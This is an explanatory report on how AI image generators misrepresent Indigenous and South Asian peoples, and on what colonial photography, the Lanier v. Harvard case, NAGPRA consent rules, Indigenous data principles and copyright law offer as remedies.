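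Qadri and colleagues, all at Google Research, ran an early study with 36 participants (15 from Pakistan, 13 from India and eight from Bangladesh). Each participant joined two 90-minute focus groups. Between the sessions, participants suggested things to test, and the researchers turned these into 120 prompts and ran each through two of four image models. Each participant then reviewed the images from four or five prompts. Those models are now obsolete, so the study's lasting value is in the kinds of failure participants identified.

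Sometimes the models did not recognise the subject. A prompt for Heer Ranjha, a famous love story about a couple from rural Punjab, produced a man dressed like a North Indian monarch and no woman. In other images, a dominant culture replaced a smaller one. Images of Bangladesh's Language Day, which honours the struggle for the Bengali language, contained Hindi text. Participants also found familiar tropes, such as dusty streets for the city of Peshawar and a veil or headscarf on every Muslim woman.

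Participants noticed different problems depending on their background. Those from an oppressed caste described the degrading Dalit tropes in depth, while others did not mention them. Pakistanis and Bangladeshis complained more than Indians that India stood in for all of South Asia. Participants also disagreed about the remedy. One Indian participant hoped that generative AI would draw attention to neglected folk art, while another feared that mass production would push its makers further into obscurity. A Pakistani participant wondered whether it was better "to just opt out", because the volume of existing media meant that the models would never be representative. All the participants spoke English, and the researchers acknowledge that most may have been urban and upper-class.

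*Back to the Communities* (Kiden, Peter and colleagues, 2025) involved 59 people from 19 countries. The researchers had planned to build a benchmark, a standard test that could rank models. They changed their plan after workshops with 34 people, where experts in cultural studies warned them against a universal test of culture. In the method they adopted, evaluators write down who they are and what they expect to see, score each picture, and then discuss the results with others from the same culture.

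The researchers tried the method on 312 images from Google's Gemini, made by running 13 prompts three times for each of eight countries: Ireland, Kazakhstan, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, South Korea, Switzerland and Uganda. Members of the research team and 16 outside evaluators each judged the images of their own country. They found stereotypes in nearly 75% of the images and demeaning connotations in about half of those.

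The stereotypes hurt some groups more than others. The Ugandan group found 60% of its images demeaning, partly because they showed only rural scenes and poorer people, even when the prompt named Kampala, the capital. The Swiss group found stereotypes in every image but considered none demeaning. Swiss evaluators explained that their country promotes the same idealised image to attract tourists, whereas a Ugandan evaluator feared that pictures of grass-thatched huts would keep tourists away. A developer who counted stereotypes without asking the people concerned would have ranked the Swiss images among the worst.

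Evaluators within a country often disagreed as well. The researchers measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree completely and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. The average across all questions was 0.53 for Pakistan, 0.01 for South Korea and slightly below zero for Nigeria. Two men in the Nigerian group were satisfied with a set of pictures that the only woman, who was also the only member still living in Nigeria, found demeaning. Among the Koreans, only the youngest evaluator objected to the repeated "double eyelids", which she thought perpetuated a harmful beauty standard. The Pakistani and Irish groups agreed more, but each consisted of women of similar age, and a company could obtain the same agreement by recruiting a few people who resemble one another.

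Only people close to the culture noticed some errors. A German-speaking Swiss evaluator spotted Bavarian lederhosen in pictures of Switzerland, but her French-speaking compatriots did not. Evaluators' feelings about the images also did not reliably reflect their content. The Irish group laughed at all the Guinness, even as one member said that "everybody must think the Irish absolutely do nothing but drink". Irish evaluators living abroad minded the drinking more than those in Ireland, because it reminded them of slights they had experienced abroad.

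These figures are rough. The researchers used convenience sampling, recruited only three or four people per group, and wrote every prompt in English. They also used countries as stand-ins for cultures, so a national panel's responses may reveal little about how a minority in that country sees its own depiction.

In one example from the workshops, a participant from Myanmar had tried almost every AI platform he could find to make pictures of the Rohingya, a persecuted and mostly Muslim minority, but none produced faces or objects he recognised. Another participant suggested that models should refuse to depict communities that have not allowed the use of their information. That rule would not have helped the first participant, who wanted models to depict his people.

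### Lost trust, lost income and cultural erosion

The errors in these pictures are well documented, and the people concerned have said plainly that many of them are offensive. There is also fairly strong evidence that the pictures damage trust. Many viewers believed Jarren was real, and Jones said that AI-generated parts would always leave doubt about whether what the characters say is true. Bayja Morgan-Banke complained that people now have to be sceptical whenever they browse the internet. This scepticism also affects real Indigenous presenters, since a viewer who has been fooled once may suspect that the next presenter is fake too.

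Lost income is a plausible harm but less well supported. Kylie Hill, a Wanyi and Kalkadoon artist, told Guenzler that Adobe's AI images take money from real artists. Bayja Morgan-Banke said AI takes jobs from an already small pool. Reconciliation SA's *Beyond appropriation* argues that accounts like Bush Legend occupy space that could support Aboriginal people telling their own stories, and Janke made the same point to NITV. None of them gives sales figures or names a commission that went to an AI generator. Some buyers of a cheap stock picture would never have hired a painter, and nobody knows how many of Jarren's followers would otherwise have watched an Indigenous ranger. But Mason did earn money by selling subscriptions to an audience he built with an Aboriginal face.

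Cultural erosion is even harder to establish. Kasosi writes that distorted images disrupt how elders pass knowledge to the young. Stasiuk and McMullan say, more cautiously, that long-term misrepresentation could affect how Indigenous people see themselves. A Bangladeshi participant in the study by Qadri and colleagues worried that people who grow up abroad would lose their cultural identity because they are less attuned to the differences that the models blur. To test these claims, researchers would have to follow young people for years and separate the effects of generated pictures from those of school, migration and television.

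AI can also help pass knowledge on. Kasosi reports that the Maasai Language AI Project in Kenya is developing tools to revitalise the Maa language, with elders guiding every step.

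## What do colonial photographs and repatriation teach about consent to be shown?

Photographers and museums showed peoples to outside audiences without their consent long before AI models did. In one US case, a court later found that a university could own photographs and still owe a duty to a descendant of the people in them. A 2024 US rule requires museums to get consent before they exhibit certain items in their own collections. Both ideas apply only partly to AI.

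### Portraits of types

In 1869 the British Colonial Office asked Thomas Henry Huxley, a biologist and president of the Ethnological Society of London, how to make a systematic photographic record of the races of the British Empire. Huxley wanted each person photographed naked beside a measuring rod, at a fixed distance from the camera, once from the front and once in profile. John Lamprey, who worked for the society, published a related method the same year. He strung silk threads across a wooden frame to make a grid of two-inch squares and had people stand against it. A reader in London could then compare the proportions of bodies photographed on different continents.

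Scientists chose the poses and were the intended audience. Captions typically gave the person's race or tribe, often without their name. The people photographed could at most refuse, and many did where they were free to. Colonial officials had trouble persuading people to undress, and some of the pictures that followed Huxley's instructions show convicts at the Breakwater prison in Cape Town.

Louis Agassiz, a Swiss zoologist at Harvard, had used more direct coercion in 1850. He promoted polygenism, the false theory that human races have separate origins. As the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court recounted in *Tamara Lanier vs. President and Fellows of Harvard College* (2022), he toured South Carolina plantations looking for people he considered racially "pure" Africans. On one, he picked out several enslaved people, including a man named Renty and his daughter Delia. At the studio of the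 photographer J.T. Zealy, Renty had to undress and Delia to strip to the waist. Zealy then made daguerreotypes, an early kind of photograph on silvered copper, in the poses and from the angles Agassiz wanted. The labels gave a first name, a supposed African origin or parentage, and the slaveholder's name. Agassiz used the pictures to support an article on the origins of human races.

Edward Curtis, an American photographer, had much more cooperation from the people he photographed. Between 1907 and 1930 he published *The North American Indian*, 20 volumes on the Native peoples of the western United States, western Canada and Alaska. Many people posed willingly, often for pay, and Curtis relied on Native interpreters and assistants. But he wanted to show a past he believed was disappearing, so he supplied old-fashioned clothing, had men re-enact war parties, and removed signs of modern life.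 In the published version of "In a Piegan Lodge", retouching hid a clock between two seated men, who presumably had no objection to it. He called a picture of Navajo riders heading into shadow "The Vanishing Race". The volumes went to libraries and wealthy subscribers.

Curtis's sitters had some say over the pose, but little over the retouching, the title or the audience. A person can therefore agree to be photographed and still have little control over how other people understand the photograph.

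### Lanier v. Harvard

The Zealy daguerreotypes apparently went to Harvard's Peabody Museum in 1936, and a museum researcher found them in an attic cabinet in 1976. The researcher was concerned about the families of the people shown, but Harvard did not act on that concern and treated the pictures as its property.

Tamara Lanier grew up with her mother's stories about Papa Renty, an enslaved man who taught himself and others to read and held secret Bible readings. After her mother died, she researched the family and concluded that she was his direct descendant. In March 2011 she wrote to Harvard's president to ask how the university used the daguerreotypes and request a formal review of her documents. The president thanked her and said that museum staff would tell her about anything new. According to Lanier's complaint, they never did. In 2014 a Peabody spokesperson told her local newspaper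 that Lanier had given the museum nothing that directly connected her ancestor to the man in the photograph.

In 2017 Renty's face appeared on the cover of a Harvard University Press book about anthropology and photography. Harvard also projected it on a large screen at a conference about universities and slavery, which Lanier attended with her daughters. The programme said that Agassiz earned acclaim while "Renty returned to invisibility". Lanier objected that this left out the racism of Agassiz's work and ignored her repeated attempts to tell Renty's story. She demanded the daguerreotypes that October and sued in March 2019.

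In most of her claims, she argued that the pictures belonged to her. She said that Renty and Delia had the right to possess them from the start, because Agassiz had obtained them by wronging the two, and that she had inherited that right. She also sued for emotional distress, for the unauthorised use of a portrait, and under the state's civil rights act. A trial judge dismissed the whole case.

In June 2022 the state's highest court upheld the dismissal of the property claims. Lanier had known by 2014 that Harvard held the pictures and rejected her account of her descent, so the three-year time limit had run out. The court would have rejected the claims anyway, because the photographer normally owns a photograph and the person in it gets no property right merely from being in it, which left nothing for a descendant to inherit. The judges noted that even the Massachusetts statute against secretly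 photographing naked people punishes the photographer without giving the victim the pictures. The civil rights claim failed because Lanier could not sue over a violation of Renty's rights. The lower court had rejected the claim about unauthorised use of a portrait because the right to control such use ends when the person pictured dies, and Lanier did not argue the point on appeal.

But the court revived Lanier's claim for negligent infliction of emotional distress and allowed her to add one for reckless infliction. It held that Harvard's "present obligations cannot be divorced from its past abuses". The court reasoned that because Harvard had been complicit in making the pictures by force, it had a duty to respond with reasonable care once Lanier came forward as a descendant, with documents, and asked for information. The court had to assume at that stage that her allegations were true,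 so it did not decide whether she was Renty's descendant or whether Harvard had harmed her.

The court also limited what Lanier could win damages for. The history of slavery is a matter of public concern, so the US Constitution's protection of free speech covers what Harvard used the pictures to say about it, however insensitive. That appeared to include the conference programme. Harvard's private treatment of Lanier's inquiries did not have the same protection.

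Harvard settled the case before trial in May 2025, agreeing to give up the daguerreotypes of Renty, Delia and five other people, as PBS reported in *Harvard ends legal battle over early photos of enslaved people* (2025). Ben Crump Law, which represented Lanier, says the settlement also included a confidential payment. By March 2026 the pictures were at the International African American Museum in Charleston, South Carolina. Harvard said it had always been eager to place them in a museum and had fought the suit because it could not confirm that Lanier was related to the people shown, according to WBUR's *Early photos of enslaved people in 1850 head home from Harvard* (2026). Because the parties settled, the court's view of ownership still stands in Massachusetts, even though Lanier got most of what she wanted.

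### Owning a picture and owing a duty

Under the ruling, Harvard's title to the daguerreotypes let it keep them, but did not settle how it had to treat someone who came forward as a descendant.

In 1969, the same court had treated control over who could see a film separately from ownership of it. The film showed mentally ill inmates of a correctional facility naked or in distress. The court barred showings to the general public but allowed them for specialist audiences, and the filmmaker kept the film and could charge for those showings.

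Chief Justice Kimberly Budd, who agreed with the result in Lanier's case, pointed out that archivists often go further than the law requires. One archive realised it held photographs of a Sun Dance, a sacred ceremony of Great Plains peoples, probably taken without the participants' knowledge or consent. It removed them from its website and contacted the Shoshone-Bannock Tribes. After talks with tribal leaders, it kept the photographs but allowed only the families of the people shown to see them.

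The legal duty in Lanier's case is narrower than that practice. It depended on Harvard's part in the original abuse and on a descendant having come forward. It required Harvard to engage carefully with her requests but did not require it to grant them. Justice Elspeth Cypher wanted to let descendants of enslaved people claim objects that resulted from their ancestors' enslavement. The majority replied that only a legislature could create such a right, and cited the federal law on Native American remains and sacred objects as an example.

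### A law that requires consent

The Native American Graves Protection and Repatriation Act (NAGPRA) of 1990 is a US law on repatriation, which here means returning remains or objects to the descendants or peoples they came from. It applies to federal agencies and to museums and universities that receive federal funds. It covers Native American human remains, objects placed with the dead, sacred objects, and objects of cultural patrimony, which belong to a group as a whole and can't be given away by any single member. A museum must generally return these on a valid request unless it can prove a right of possession, for example by showing that someone with the authority to sell the object did so.

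For more than three decades, museums could often exhibit such things while the process dragged on. Since January 2024, new regulations have required museums to obtain free, prior and informed consent before they exhibit covered items, give anyone access to them or allow research on them. The Department of the Interior first proposed requiring museums only to limit access and research, as it explained in *Native American Graves Protection and Repatriation Act Systematic Processes* (2023). After many tribes and others asked for something stronger, the department replaced "limit" with a duty to obtain consent and added exhibition. It reasoned that the eventual recipients already have an interest in the items, and that display or study could harm them physically or spiritually.

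Under the National NAGPRA Program's *Guidance on the Native American Graves Protection and Repatriation Act (NAGPRA)* (2024), a museum that gets no reply to its inquiries may not treat silence as permission to exhibit an item covered by the act. It also may not exhibit the item if it cannot work out whom to ask. A display that a tribe has already agreed to can stay. The museum can hide other covered items behind a curtain or vinyl panel for now, so it need not empty its galleries.

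Museums responded to the consent rule in different ways. The Field Museum in Chicago covered several displays, First American Art Magazine reported. The American Museum of Natural History in New York closed two large halls but kept open its Northwest Coast Hall, which it had reworked with Indigenous communities and curators and reopened in 2022. The Ohio History Connection developed a new exhibition with tribes to meet the rule, according to ICT, a Native news outlet. These exhibitions suggest that museums can follow a consent rule without leaving cases empty if they involve communities before designing the display.

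In August 2026 the Speed Art Museum in Kentucky returned 24 objects to Oklahoma tribes, including a turtle amulet, a Cheyenne cradle board and beaded bags, as Lee reported in *Speed Art Museum Returns 24 Native Artifacts to Oklahoma Tribes* (2026). But two months earlier Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii had written to 15 institutions about their slow progress on returns, according to Maui Now's *Schatz presses Museums and Universities to quickly return Native ancestral remains* (2026). The 15 included Harvard and the Ohio History Connection, so a museum can get consent for a new exhibition and still be slow to return what it has in storage.

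### Who counts as the claimant

A museum first looks for lineal descendants, who can trace their ancestry to the person whose remains or belongings it holds. If it finds none, it looks for a tribe or Native Hawaiian organisation with a "cultural affiliation", meaning a reasonably identifiable connection to the item. The 2024 regulations made the connection easier to establish. One type of information can now be enough, such as where someone dug the item up, and the connection no longer has to be proved by a preponderance of the evidence.

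The consent stage involves more people, because the museum has to consult every lineal descendant and every tribe with a potential affiliation. If they disagree about an item's care, the museum must record the disagreement, but the guidance includes no rule for deciding whose answer prevails.

Only tribes that the federal government recognises can make a claim in their own right. Of the 53 public comments that addressed this point, 40 supported giving other Indian groups standing. The Department of the Interior replied that it could not widen the definition in the 1990 act, although such groups can join a recognised tribe's claim. The system works partly because the government keeps a list of recognised tribes, but that list also excludes some people who may well have a good claim.

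### Objections to the rule

Some critics think the department has upset a compromise. Elizabeth Weiss, an anthropologist quoted by The College Fix, argues that Congress meant in 1990 to return only certain kinds of object and leave the rest available for study. Her main objection is that the new regulations widen definitions. Archaeologists in Wyoming have sued the government on similar grounds. Apparently in the same dispute, a federal judge has temporarily stopped the government from giving up control of six collections, according to Law360's *Archaeologists Win Bid To Halt Transfer Of Native Artifacts*.

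The Goldwater Institute, a think tank that campaigns for limited government, says research on Arizona's prehistoric past has largely ceased because repatriation policies expanded, and that the new regulations made matters worse. That would be a serious loss if true, but a strict rule need not end research. A Senate report on the 1990 act described one tribe that buried returned remains in a crypt built so that scientists could reopen it and continue their study.

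Much of this disagreement is about what "balance" means. Some critics want museums to weigh science against the wishes of tribes in each decision. The department answers that Congress already did this when it wrote the act, and that a scientific study can delay a return but not prevent it.

Other complaints concern workload. The rule caused much debate and confusion among museum staff, according to the American Alliance of Museums' *Reflecting on Duty of Care* (2025). Krupa noted in *Duty of Care* (2025) that it also brought tribal preservation offices a new round of consultations on a new subject. The right to be asked is less useful to a small office that receives more letters than it can answer, although under this rule the item stays off display if the office doesn't reply.

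NAGPRA gives tribes no claim on a museum in London or Berlin. According to the International Indian Treaty Council's *IITC Highlights Important Recommendations in the Draft Final Report* (2026), the UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues, an advisory body, approved a draft report in May 2026 that repeated a 2024 request to UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency. The request was for UNESCO to develop an international repatriation mechanism with Indigenous peoples. This was a recommendation, and another UN body still had to adopt the draft. The proposed mechanism covers ancestral remains, cultural patrimony and sacred objects, so most photographs of people would probably fall outside it even if UNESCO agrees.

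### Descendants who want the pictures shown

Showing these pictures can be the decent course. Lanier wanted the public to see Renty. The Charleston museum plans to centre an exhibition about the seven people's lives on prints from the daguerreotypes.

The artist Carrie Mae Weems had already used the Zealy images in the 1990s. She enlarged them, tinted them red and put her own words over them, including "You became a scientific profile" on one portrait. Harvard threatened to sue her, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The institution that had acquired the pictures through slavery was trying to restrict a Black artist's display of them.

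Indigenous people have reused colonial pictures too. In the 1930s the anthropologist Norman Tindale photographed and measured Aboriginal people on missions and government settlements across Australia. Aboriginal families now use his records to trace relatives, and the artist Vernon Ah Kee made large drawings of his grandfather and great-grandfather from Tindale's portraits of them.

Curtis's work also found a later use in the community it depicted. His 1914 film *In the Land of the Head Hunters* used Kwakwaka'wakw actors in British Columbia. Canadian law then banned the potlatch, the ceremonial feast to which many of their dances belonged, but the actors could perform the dances for the camera. Almost a century later, descendants of the cast helped present a restored version alongside live dancing. The plot was melodrama, but the film recorded dances, carvings and relatives that the community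 wanted to see.

A rule that simply deleted colonial pictures would have taken these uses away. It would also have removed evidence of what the photographers did.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

Colonial photographs are plausible training material for image models. Many are old enough to be out of copyright, libraries have digitised them in bulk, and websites copy them freely. Outsiders can't tell how many a particular company has trained on, but a developer that collects pictures from the public internet would have to deliberately exclude them. A model trained on Curtis's prints and captions would learn to associate Native Americans with feathers, sepia and a solemn stare, but it would not learn that Curtis had retouched a clock out of one of the pictures.

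With AI images, outsiders again control the pose and caption. Keagan Mason had more control over his AI presenter, Bush Legend, than Curtis had over his sitters, since Curtis needed living people to turn up and could lose them if he offended them. Huxley's plan ran into trouble because people refused to undress. Refusal was the only power many colonial subjects had, and it disappears when someone can generate an Aboriginal elder without anyone's cooperation.

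A critic could reply that generated pictures lack what made the Zealy images so terrible, since nobody forces a real person to strip and the person shown may never have existed. This difference is substantial because the Massachusetts court based Harvard's duty on the coercion of particular people and on a descendant's link to them, and an invented elder has no descendants.

An AI image can still be objectionable when it shows no real person. The scientists who measured people in the nineteenth century were not much interested in individuals either. From the late 1870s, the English scientist Francis Galton laid photographs of several faces over one another to obtain the features of a supposed type, such as a violent criminal. He wrote that the result represented "no man in particular". An image model works differently, but a request for "an Indigenous Australian" also produces a picture of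 no one in particular that viewers may take as representative. The comparison with these older photographs is therefore a fairly strong argument about stereotypes but a weak one about privacy.

The other big difference is physical. A daguerreotype has no negative, so each plate is unique, and Harvard could send the plates to Charleston. Training a model on a picture slightly adjusts a very large set of numbers that millions of other pictures also adjust, and no one can pick out the part that came from Renty. Models can sometimes reproduce a training picture almost exactly, especially one that appeared many times in the data. A developer can block such a copy but can't return what the model has learned about how people like Renty look.

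Repatriation had a version of this problem before AI. Radical Death Studies' *NAGPRA in the Digital Age* notes that after a museum returns a sacred object and takes its photographs offline, pictures of the object remain in scholars' articles. The journal *Southeastern Archaeology* responded with a policy against publishing images of Indigenous sacred objects or ancestors' remains. The policy doesn't remove images from old issues, but it keeps the journal from publishing new copies.

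### Which remedies carry over

Consent before display can work for AI if the rule is as selective as the one for museums. NAGPRA does not require a museum to ask before exhibiting every Native American item. A comparable rule for image models might cover ceremonial body paint, restricted designs and the recognisable dead, but exclude a picture of an Aboriginal man waiting for a bus. Identifying whom to ask is harder. A curator usually has a catalogue card that gives some idea of an object's origin. A model that invents body paint has no such record, and the pattern may belong to nobody or resemble several groups' designs. If a developer followed the museum default of not displaying an item when uncertain, it would have to refuse most requests for a painted elder, including those from Aboriginal users. A museum can avoid a similar problem by letting families in, as the archive with the Sun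 Dance photographs did, but a chatbot usually can't reliably identify its users.

Removing photographs from datasets helps only with future models. If a people identified photographs of a restricted ceremony, a developer could delete them before the next training run, and the next model would be less likely to reproduce the ceremony accurately. The developer would also have to find copies on other websites. Removal on a large scale could make ordinary depictions worse. If developers took out every colonial photograph of Aboriginal people, the pictures with invented markings that Adobe Stock sold would make up a larger share of those left. Removal therefore suits restricted material better than pictures that are merely old or unflattering.

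The duty in Lanier's case applies to AI developers more easily than the property questions do, at least as a moral standard, because a developer can answer a descendant's letter without returning anything. It could tell a family whether a named archive was in its training data, stop outputs that closely copy an ancestor's portrait, and give notice before using that portrait in its own publicity. The Massachusetts ruling does not require this of AI companies, which did not take the original photographs. But a company that knowingly trains on coerced pictures and hears from a descendant is in a position uncomfortably like Harvard's in 2011.

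Shared captioning is probably the archival practice that transfers best to AI. An archive could let families add names, correct the people and place listed, and state restrictions, perhaps with Traditional Knowledge (TK) Labels, the digital tags communities use to state their rules for using material. A developer that kept this text with the pictures would train its model on better descriptions than "native" or "slave". The benefit would be modest if a few thousand corrected captions were mixed with billions of careless ones, and a caption can't change the fact that someone was photographed unwillingly. But descendants could add what Agassiz and Curtis left out. Lanier, for instance, could note under Renty's picture that he taught people to read.

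## What control do Indigenous data rules and the law give over AI depictions?

Indigenous peoples have fairly good control over the records they hold themselves, but very little over the pictures AI models make of them. Their data rules set out how archives, researchers and companies should treat material from a community. Copyright and a few other laws protect particular works and secrets. None of these gives Indigenous peoples a general right to decide how AI depicts them.

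### Principles for data about a people

In Canada, First Nations developed the OCAP principles of ownership, control, access and possession in the late 1990s while designing their own health survey. Outside researchers had often collected data on reserves and taken it away. Under OCAP, a community collectively owns information about itself, much as a person owns their personal information. It controls research from the choice of questions to the storage of answers. It can access data about itself wherever that data is held, and decide who else sees it. Possession means physical custody, which matters because whoever has the files can refuse to hand them over.

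A company that scrapes a First Nation's photographs from a museum's website ignores all four OCAP principles. But OCAP is not a statute, and it binds outsiders mainly when a funder, an ethics board or a contract requires them to follow it.

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles in 2019 in response to a campaign for open scientific data. Under that campaign's principles, data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable, which also makes it easy to scrape. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Under CARE, people who hold data should recognise a community's authority over it, show how their use of it benefits the community, and judge harm from the community's point of view.

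CARE also comes closer than OCAP to dealing with depiction. Under its ethics principle, data should not stigmatise Indigenous peoples or portray them in terms of what they lack. A model that drew every Aboriginal family as poor would clearly breach that principle. But CARE has no test for compliance and nobody to check it, so a developer could endorse it without changing any of the images its model produces.

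In New Zealand, the Māori data sovereignty network Te Mana Raraunga published its principles in 2018. The network wants each dataset to have a record of its whakapapa, or genealogy, including who collected it and why, and to be stored within the country where possible. It also accepts that collective rights will sometimes prevail over an individual's. It defines Māori data as data that Māori produce or that is about Māori and the environments they have relationships with. A generated picture of a Māori dancer is arguably "about Māori" even if no Māori person supplied anything, so the definition could cover a model's output. However, the network had mostly records and statistics in mind, and the definition is not binding.

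### A licence, a set of labels and an archive

Three other tools turn such principles into something a person can use.

Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster that Peter-Lucas Jones heads, wrote the Kaitiakitanga licence after it collected hundreds of hours of Māori speech to train a speech recogniser. Under the licence, whose name means guardianship, Te Hiku looks after the recordings without claiming to own them. Anyone who wants to use them needs permission, and the benefits should return to Māori. Te Hiku rejected ordinary open-source terms because the companies with the most computing power would gain the most from free data.

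A licence has more legal force than a principle, but only over people who accept it or who need permission to copy the material. OpenAI trained Whisper, a speech recogniser it released in 2022, on 1,381 hours of Māori audio from the internet. Te Hiku's staff publicly asked where the audio had come from and who had given OpenAI the right to use it. A licence on one broadcaster's recordings can't stop a company from finding other recordings.

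A community often has no licence to offer, because a museum or a photographer's heirs own the copyright or the copyright has expired. Local Contexts, an organisation founded in 2010, developed Traditional Knowledge (TK) Labels for this situation. A community chooses from about 20 labels, which cover things like attribution, commercial use, the season when people may view something, and material for women or men only, and then rewrites the standard text in its own words. The Passamaquoddy, a people of Maine and New Brunswick, put labels on wax cylinder recordings from 1890 that the Library of Congress holds. Their non-commercial label means roughly "this is not sold".

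Local Contexts also offers Notices, which museums and researchers apply themselves. They use a Notice to tell visitors that Indigenous people have an interest in an item, or that the record of its origin is incomplete. A community can add a Label later. Both tools depend on visitors choosing to respect them, since ignoring a Label is not in itself unlawful.

Mukurtu, free archive software that grew out of work with the Warumungu community in Tennant Creek, central Australia, can block people from viewing restricted items. Staff assign each item one or more access rules, called protocols, and the software checks a visitor's account against them before showing the item, so a woman might see recordings that her brother can't. This suits communities whose rules depend on who is looking, but somebody has to keep the accounts up to date, and any member who can view a photograph can also save a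 copy and post it elsewhere.

### How a photograph loses its label

Suppose an archive holds a photograph from the 1930s of women painted for a ceremony. Their descendants decide that anyone may see it but nobody may sell it, and they attach two TK Labels, one for attribution and one for non-commercial use.

The archive's database stores the Labels in the photograph's record. The public web page shows them as icons with a few lines of text next to the picture, so a visitor will probably notice them. But the picture is a separate file with its own web address, and it contains the terms only if the archive also writes them into the file's metadata. Even then, many websites remove metadata when someone uploads a copy.

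A dataset builder then finds the page. The builders of LAION-5B, an open collection of 5.85 billion image and text pairs from 2022, worked from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They used software to score how well each picture matched its alt text, the short description that pages include for blind visitors, and discarded poor matches. For each remaining picture, they kept the web address, alt text, dimensions and some automatic scores, but not the rest of the page.

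The Labels are lost at this point. A description such as "Women painted for ceremony, 1934" would be kept without the non-commercial terms. If the archive put those terms in the alt text to preserve them, the image-text pair might get a lower score, because a condition of use isn't visible in a photograph.

Next, a program downloads the picture, usually shrinks it and saves it as a new file. By default, the popular downloader img2dataset skips any picture whose server sends a "noai" instruction. A TK Label is not such an instruction, but an archive could send both. The developer may then replace the caption. OpenAI reported in 2023 that 95% of the captions it used to train its image model DALL·E 3 were machine-written. A captioning program describes what it can detect, perhaps "women with white body paint", so it may leave out the people's name and the date.

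A model's weights have no field for recording permission, so when a user later asks the model to depict painted women, it has no label to look up.

Commercial developers rarely publish their datasets, and some may keep more information than LAION did. A dataset builder could easily add a column for Labels, and a developer could then leave out every picture marked as restricted. The obstacle so far has been that no one requires them to do this.

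### Pictures with no labelled item behind them

Even if every Label survived, each would apply only to the item it was attached to. A user can ask for a painted elder without uploading or naming any photograph, and the model will draw on what it learned from tourist snapshots, shop listings, film stills and other people's fakes.

For ABC News' *Calls to protect Indigenous intellectual property from AI 'cultural theft'* (2025), journalists at Australia's public broadcaster typed prompts into ChatGPT and Midjourney and got a virtual gallery of Aboriginal-style dot paintings. An Aboriginal artist who objected to one of those pictures would have trouble identifying a labelled work that it misused, because there may not be one.

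Indigenous data rules mostly govern the data that goes into a model, whereas many complaints about depiction are about what the model produces. Critics of Bush Legend, the invented Aboriginal presenter, would object just as much if every photograph in the model's training data had been used with permission. Conversely, training a model on a scraped ceremonial photograph would wrong the people it came from even if the model never produced anything resembling the photograph.

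Control over inputs still has some value. It can keep restricted designs out of training data, and it lets a community that supplies data negotiate contract terms on outputs, for instance that the finished model must refuse requests to depict a certain ceremony. Those terms would bind the company that signed, but not a competitor that never needed the data.

*Relational Futures* (2026), a Macquarie University report, recommends building Indigenous data sovereignty into all AI systems, including consent and community governance of data. It also recommends formal decision-making roles for Indigenous people and enforceable standards. The formal roles would probably matter most for depiction, because a person with a vote on a model's release could object to its pictures wherever the data came from.

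### The UN Declaration

International standards on Indigenous rights focus less on the data that goes into AI systems. The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples in 2007. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against it, but all four later endorsed it. Three of the Declaration's articles are relevant to AI pictures.

Article 11 recognises the right to maintain, protect and develop a culture's past, present and future manifestations, including designs, ceremonies and visual arts. States should provide redress when others take a people's cultural or spiritual property without free, prior and informed consent, or against its laws and customs. This fits a scraped photograph of a ceremony well but an invented ceremony badly, because it's unclear what anyone has taken when the ceremony is invented.

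Article 15 bears more directly on depiction. Under it, Indigenous peoples have a right to the dignity and diversity of their cultures, which education and public information should reflect appropriately, and states should combat prejudice. Depictions that flatten a culture clearly fail to reflect its diversity. But the article was written with schoolbooks and public information in mind, and it is debatable whether a picture that a private company makes for one user counts as public information.

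Article 31 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples is the broadest relevant provision. It gives Indigenous peoples a right to control their heritage, including their knowledge and what lawyers call traditional cultural expressions, along with any intellectual property in these. Traditional cultural expressions include designs, stories, music and dances. A people could reasonably argue that control over a ceremony includes control over convincing imitations of it.

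That argument would fail in most courts. A General Assembly declaration does not bind states as a treaty does, and it binds companies even less, so an Aboriginal elder can't sue OpenAI under article 31. The Declaration can still influence judges, and a parliament can give it effect, as Canada's did in 2021 when it committed the federal government to align its laws with it.

### Why copyright does not protect a style

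Copyright law does bind companies, but it protects only particular works. An artist can stop someone from copying a painting or a substantial part of it, but not from making a new painting with the same kind of dots, colours or lines. Otherwise the first artist to use a technique could shut out everyone who came later, including younger artists from her own community.

A generator's output often slightly resembles thousands of works without closely resembling any of them. The more widely a model blends its sources, the harder it is for any one artist to show copying, which benefits the developer. Training raises a separate issue because developers usually copy whole works to train on them. A court could find that this copying infringed copyright even if none of the model's pictures did.

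Copyright is also a poor fit for art that belongs to a clan. A chapter from the Parliament of Australia, *The commercial opportunity of protecting Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property*, begins by describing intellectual property as the creations of an individual's mind. Hugh Stephens Blog's *Can You Copyright a Totem Pole?* (2026) concludes that copyright can usually cover a pole carved by the Haida, a First Nation on Canada's Pacific coast, if it is attributable to one carver or a small group. Traditionally, though, a pole belonged to the clan. The law may therefore recognise the carver but not the people whose crests the carver used.

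Copyright also has a time limit, which in Australia is 70 years after the author's death. Okely points out that designs hundreds or thousands of years old are unprotected, so an AI system can generate them without breaching copyright. She adds that a purely AI-generated picture probably has no copyright of its own, because no human author made the necessary intellectual effort. That would not help a clan whose design appears in the picture, because anyone could then copy the picture too.

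Artists also have moral rights, which include credit for their work and protection against derogatory treatment. Okely thinks AI training or AI-generated pictures could infringe these rights. That might help a living painter whose work a model closely imitates, but moral rights belong to individual authors, so a language group does not hold them.

### Carpets and printed cloth

Australian judges have extended copyright to give communities some protection. In *Milpurrurru v Indofurn* (1994), a Perth company had imported carpets from Vietnam that reproduced works by eight Aboriginal artists, five of whom had died. The manufacturers had found several of the works in an educational portfolio. One of the living artists, Banduk Marika, had made a print connected with a sacred waterhole. People would now walk on the image, and under her people's law she could be held responsible for its misuse even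 though she had known nothing about the carpets.

The Federal Court of Australia found infringement, including in some carpets with simplified designs. It awarded about A$188,000, partly for the cultural harm and personal distress the living artists had suffered. At the artists' request, the court made the award to them as a group so that they could divide it according to their own customs. The judge thus accepted that copying can harm an Aboriginal artist in a way that it would not harm others. But he could compensate that harm only because the artists owned copyright and the company had copied identifiable works.

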